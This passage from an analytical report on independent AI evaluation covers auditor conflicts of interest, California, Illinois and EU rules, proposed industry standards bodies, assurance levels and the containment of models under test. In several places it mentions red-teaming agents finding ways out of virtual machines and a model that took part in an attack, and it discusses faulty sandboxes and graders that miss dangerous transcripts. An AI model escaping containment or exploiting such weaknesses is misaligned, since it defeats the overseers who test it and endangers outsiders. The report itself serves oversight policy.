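Evaluators say they feel this pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a State Assembly member who worked on California's auditing laws, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from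 killing us all*. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that pure independence is "nearly impossible" while the field is so undeveloped. None of them named a finding that an evaluator had softened or withheld, but their accounts are still good evidence of the pressure because evaluators have little to gain by admitting it.

Evaluators may also depend on developers for their tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The credits probably made the investigation more thorough, but they also meant that the company under investigation supplied a tool for examining the evidence.

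A developer that can choose its evaluator can get a misleading result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing. If the developer hires one evaluator and publishes the report, it has a 20% chance of a clean result. If it hires five confidentially and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), if the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees a parallel in the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

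Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. An evaluator whose only income is $1 million a year from each of four developers would lose a quarter of it if one developer took offence and dropped it. If the pool paid the evaluator instead, it would lose nothing unless the pool's managers took the developer's side. But the developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time, or give less information to a strict one. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluators, and the evaluators would need a legal right of access.

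In a September letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for less than this. They want developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control over their reports and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each developer admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, provided each group could publish without permission.

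### What the law requires

Governments have so far written more rules about auditors than about the machines auditors use.

| Law or proposal | Legal force | Requirements for the auditor | Requirements for test infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, but developers need not use the auditors it recognises | Expertise, independence, sound methods | None directly, though applicants must describe their technologies and methods |
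| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration from 2029 | Registration, independence, a signed report | None in the official summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with annual audits from 2028 | Separate from the developer | An auditor could comply without testing every sandbox |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Skills, information security, confidentiality | State-of-the-art tools, and tests that others can reproduce |
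| California's November 2026 report | Proposal | A licence that the state can revoke | Verified containment by developers |

SB 813 creates the title of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose the title. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The hope of repeat business could still influence an IVO, which is what the evaluators complain about.

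The law doesn't mention test environments, but the agency could still regulate them. Applicants must describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they plan to use. The agency must consider poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, and a sandbox left open to the internet might count as such a lapse. The law's criteria for IVOs are only a minimum, so the agency could probably add a connection test or live monitoring without a new law. It would also need to add a duty to report containment failures, because an IVO's annual report has to cover its methods, funding and governance but not these failures.

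In an early version of SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI models, and a developer sued over a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version would have had a state commission write the standards for assessing models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law contains neither provision. It calls for the agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

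Dropping the presumption was sensible. When nobody has shown that the tests are reliable, a legal benefit for passing them would encourage developers to look for the easiest certifier.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct through the register, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit, which would let an auditor join the company as soon as the audit ends.

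SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 applies the same definition, a company such as Irregular might not have to register to run a hacking test that a developer commissions voluntarily. The register could therefore leave out some of the tests most likely to harm outsiders.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an audit every year. This gives them a reason to hire auditors, which California's two laws do not.

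The EU's rules come closer to covering the test apparatus. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not specify how to show that a sandbox or grader meets this standard. The accompanying code of practice calls for tests that measure what they are meant to measure and that others can reproduce. It also calls on developers to use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception may be necessary while evaluators are few, but it gives developers little reason to help more of them qualify.

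The European Commission can also bypass the developer's choice of evaluator by testing a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. Those experts could still produce a wrong score if their grader was faulty.

California may soon adopt stronger rules. After the incidents of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four outside experts to advise on updating the state's laws and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and recommends that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

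Under the plan, IVOs would need a licence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The report also suggests that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than any rule in SB 813.

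Two of the recommendations concern containment. Developers would have to show that they can shut a model down, and report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The governor's summary places the containment duty on AI companies and doesn't mention a similar duty for evaluators, although the faulty machines in the Irregular cases belonged to the evaluator.

Another recommendation could backfire. According to CalMatters, the report proposes funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. If audits were compulsory, the surcharge would be a modest tax on large companies. If audits remained voluntary, it would discourage developers from commissioning more of them by making each one more expensive.

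These recommendations are not binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended a similar approach, in which evaluators work inside the developer with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Most frontier models come from companies based elsewhere, so the committee suggests that a developer training abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An embedded evaluator could examine the developer's sandbox every day but might come to depend on colleagues' goodwill, which is a reason to move evaluators between companies.

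### What developers have offered

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement in which large AI companies promise internal controls and outside assessments of whether those controls work. It also calls for an independent committee of each company's board to oversee the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to make an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, another could hire a firm with no ties to it and give it full access, and both would comply. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from a stricter definition, but her criticism is fair. Because the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, it is also unlikely to ensure that the auditor's sandbox works.

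Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a more developed scheme in July. He wants a US-backed standards body and compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Developers would share a model for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and perhaps later as a requirement. Business Standard reports that the body would update its tests every quarter and exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

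Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since worked on their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched by the end of November.

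The main difference between SAFA and FINRA is that SAFA lacks oversight. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules, so brokers cannot just agree on weak ones. The developers first looked for a partner in government. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

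SAFA may do more for test infrastructure than the accord does. It would set rules for reporting incidents and create a system for qualifying auditors. The criteria would cover an auditor's expertise, technical capacity and security infrastructure, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*. "Security infrastructure" could include sandboxes, or it could mean only measures to protect the developer's secrets. Developers have an interest in secrecy, so a SAFA standard might cover it more thoroughly than protecting the public from an escaped model.

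The plan also has a conflict of interest, because the companies being evaluated would control the body that decides which evaluators are qualified. Candidates for scientific adviser reportedly included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. Her expertise would be valuable, but one of METR's leaders would then sit on the body that qualifies METR and its competitors. It is unclear whether the group had asked her, since 李 reports that it had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

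Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to some independent testing and to common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the commitments.

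### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two reports can both be called an "independent audit" even if one auditor read documents the developer selected and the other searched the developer's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit covers | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
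| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same, with the greatest confidence | Not yet |

A higher level generally requires deeper access. The types of access the paper lists include a model's internal computations, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices, or an AI system could summarise material that the auditor may not see. A summary would create another measurement problem, because the auditor would have to trust the system that wrote it.

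The levels would have helped readers in a case like OpenAI's. An auditor at AAL-1 might have received a diagram that correctly showed no direct route from the sandbox to the internet. At AAL-2, the auditor could have looked at the configuration and asked engineers about the supporting software that was connected to the internet. Neither audit would necessarily have revealed the unknown flaw, but the AAL-2 audit would have been more likely to show that the isolation depended on that software.

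A high level gives much less information about the auditor's own tools. If a developer hands over every record but the auditor's grader misses one dangerous transcript in ten, the report may still be wrong. The paper deals with this problem separately, by asking for tests that measure the right thing, procedures that others can repeat and criteria that companies cannot game. A report could therefore carry two ratings, one for how much the auditor had to take on trust from the developer and another for how well someone had checked the auditor's sandbox and grader.

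The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that non-profit after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, whose organisations might gain if more developers had to buy audits. But the new body would also inspect some of those organisations, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal.

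Inspectors could check evaluators by planting mistakes in a practice sandbox, such as an open port or a password that never expires. To pass, an evaluator might have to find at least 18 of 20. One that misses 30% of such mistakes would have only about a 4% chance of passing. The exercise would test skill rather than paperwork, without exposing any developer's secrets, but it would not show whether the evaluator takes the same care in its everyday work.

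### Government, industry or licensed private bodies?

Only a government can compel access, fine a developer or stop a test against the developer's wishes. It is also accountable to the people an escaped model might harm, and it doesn't depend on developers' contracts for income. Government institutes can also have technical expertise. AISI, for example, builds tools that other evaluators use, and after its own failure it redesigned its tests with advice from the national cyber security agency.

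AISI's incident also shows that public ownership does not make a sandbox safe. Its staff had no commercial reason to grant internet access but still misjudged the risk. Other governments may lack the necessary people. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has enough expertise or money, though developers who want to run their own standards body have a reason to emphasise this. The FAA's simulator programme illustrates the risk of increasing inspections without adding staff.

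Governments can also be slow. California gave itself about 16 months from the signing of SB 813 to write its criteria. A body that updated its tests every quarter, as Hassabis proposes, could have revised them five times in that period.

Industry can move faster because its engineers operate the systems and know where they fail. OpenAI learned from its own red-teaming agents that virtual machines were weaker than many evaluators assumed, and an outside committee might have needed months to discover this. Companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would damage all of them, which led nuclear operators to create INPO after Three Mile Island.

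But INPO works alongside a regulator that can shut down a reactor, and its members cannot easily leave. SAFA would have neither advantage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and a voluntary body can do little about a company that never joins. SAFA's strongest punishment would be to expel a member, which could leave the most careless developer with no supervision.

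Under a licensing system, the state decides what evaluators must achieve, and competing private bodies work out how to test for it. These bodies can pay higher salaries than a government, try different methods and specialise in biology or hacking. Unlike a government department, an evaluator that fails can lose its licence while others continue the work. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's November report, has long argued for this kind of regulation.

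Competition only helps if evaluators compete on quality. If developers choose and pay them, they may compete on leniency instead, and the PIP case showed how little a certifier may notice when the manufacturer is its customer. The government therefore needs enough experts of its own to recognise bad work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued to Fathom that accreditors must sit above the auditors and keep them to the same rules. If the accreditors also depend on fees from the people they check, they have the same conflict of interest, so the final overseer must be someone who doesn't depend on such fees.

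A test environment can use all three approaches. A government can require that a model under test does not reach outsiders, and give inspectors a right to enter. Engineers from developers and evaluators can write the detailed checks, since they see new weaknesses first. Licensed inspectors, assigned by someone other than the developer, can then carry out the checks. This arrangement suits containment well because the government would not need deep knowledge of AI to understand the result of a connection test. It suits graders less well, because a regulator that cannot judge whether a score is right will find it hard to tell whether an evaluator is competent or only confident.

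### The risk of setting standards too early

A standard can keep smaller companies out of a market even if nobody intends it to, because the cost of an assessment is hardest on small developers and small evaluators. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would reduce this burden, but someone would still have to decide where the frontier begins. SAFA would define which models need assessment, so its founders could influence which of their competitors had to pay.

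Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have more reason to worry. 李 reports concern that SAFA could shut them out of writing the standards. The standards themselves could also exclude them. California's proposal would require developers to show that they can shut a model down, but nobody can recall copies that are already on other people's computers. There is a good safety argument for this requirement, but it would also protect closed-model developers from some of their cheapest competition. A standards body that includes only closed-model developers might not look closely at whether it supports the requirement for safety or for commercial advantage.

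Licensing could also put small evaluators at a disadvantage. A licence that required a long record of formal audits would favour large consultancies, which already have lawyers and quality managers. A ten-person group that is unusually good at finding flaws in sandboxes may have neither. Testing evaluators on planted faults would give such a group a fairer chance to show its skill.

Early standards can also make weak methods permanent. If a regulator had required in 2025 that every dangerous test use a virtual machine, evaluators could have complied throughout 2026 while OpenAI's agents were finding ways out of virtual machines. Companies would have had less reason to pay for anything stronger. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, according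 to Jefferson Public Radio. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent performative testing.

Both of them may be right, because the effect depends on what the minimum is. A rule that only requires a virtual machine encourages people to do no more than that. If developers must instead show that a model cannot reach an outside system, the requirement becomes harder to meet as models improve, without anyone rewriting it. Inspectors still need a method for checking the result, and that method will go out of date. But a regulator can replace a test procedure more quickly than a law, especially if the law sets a date by which the regulator must review the procedure or let it expire.
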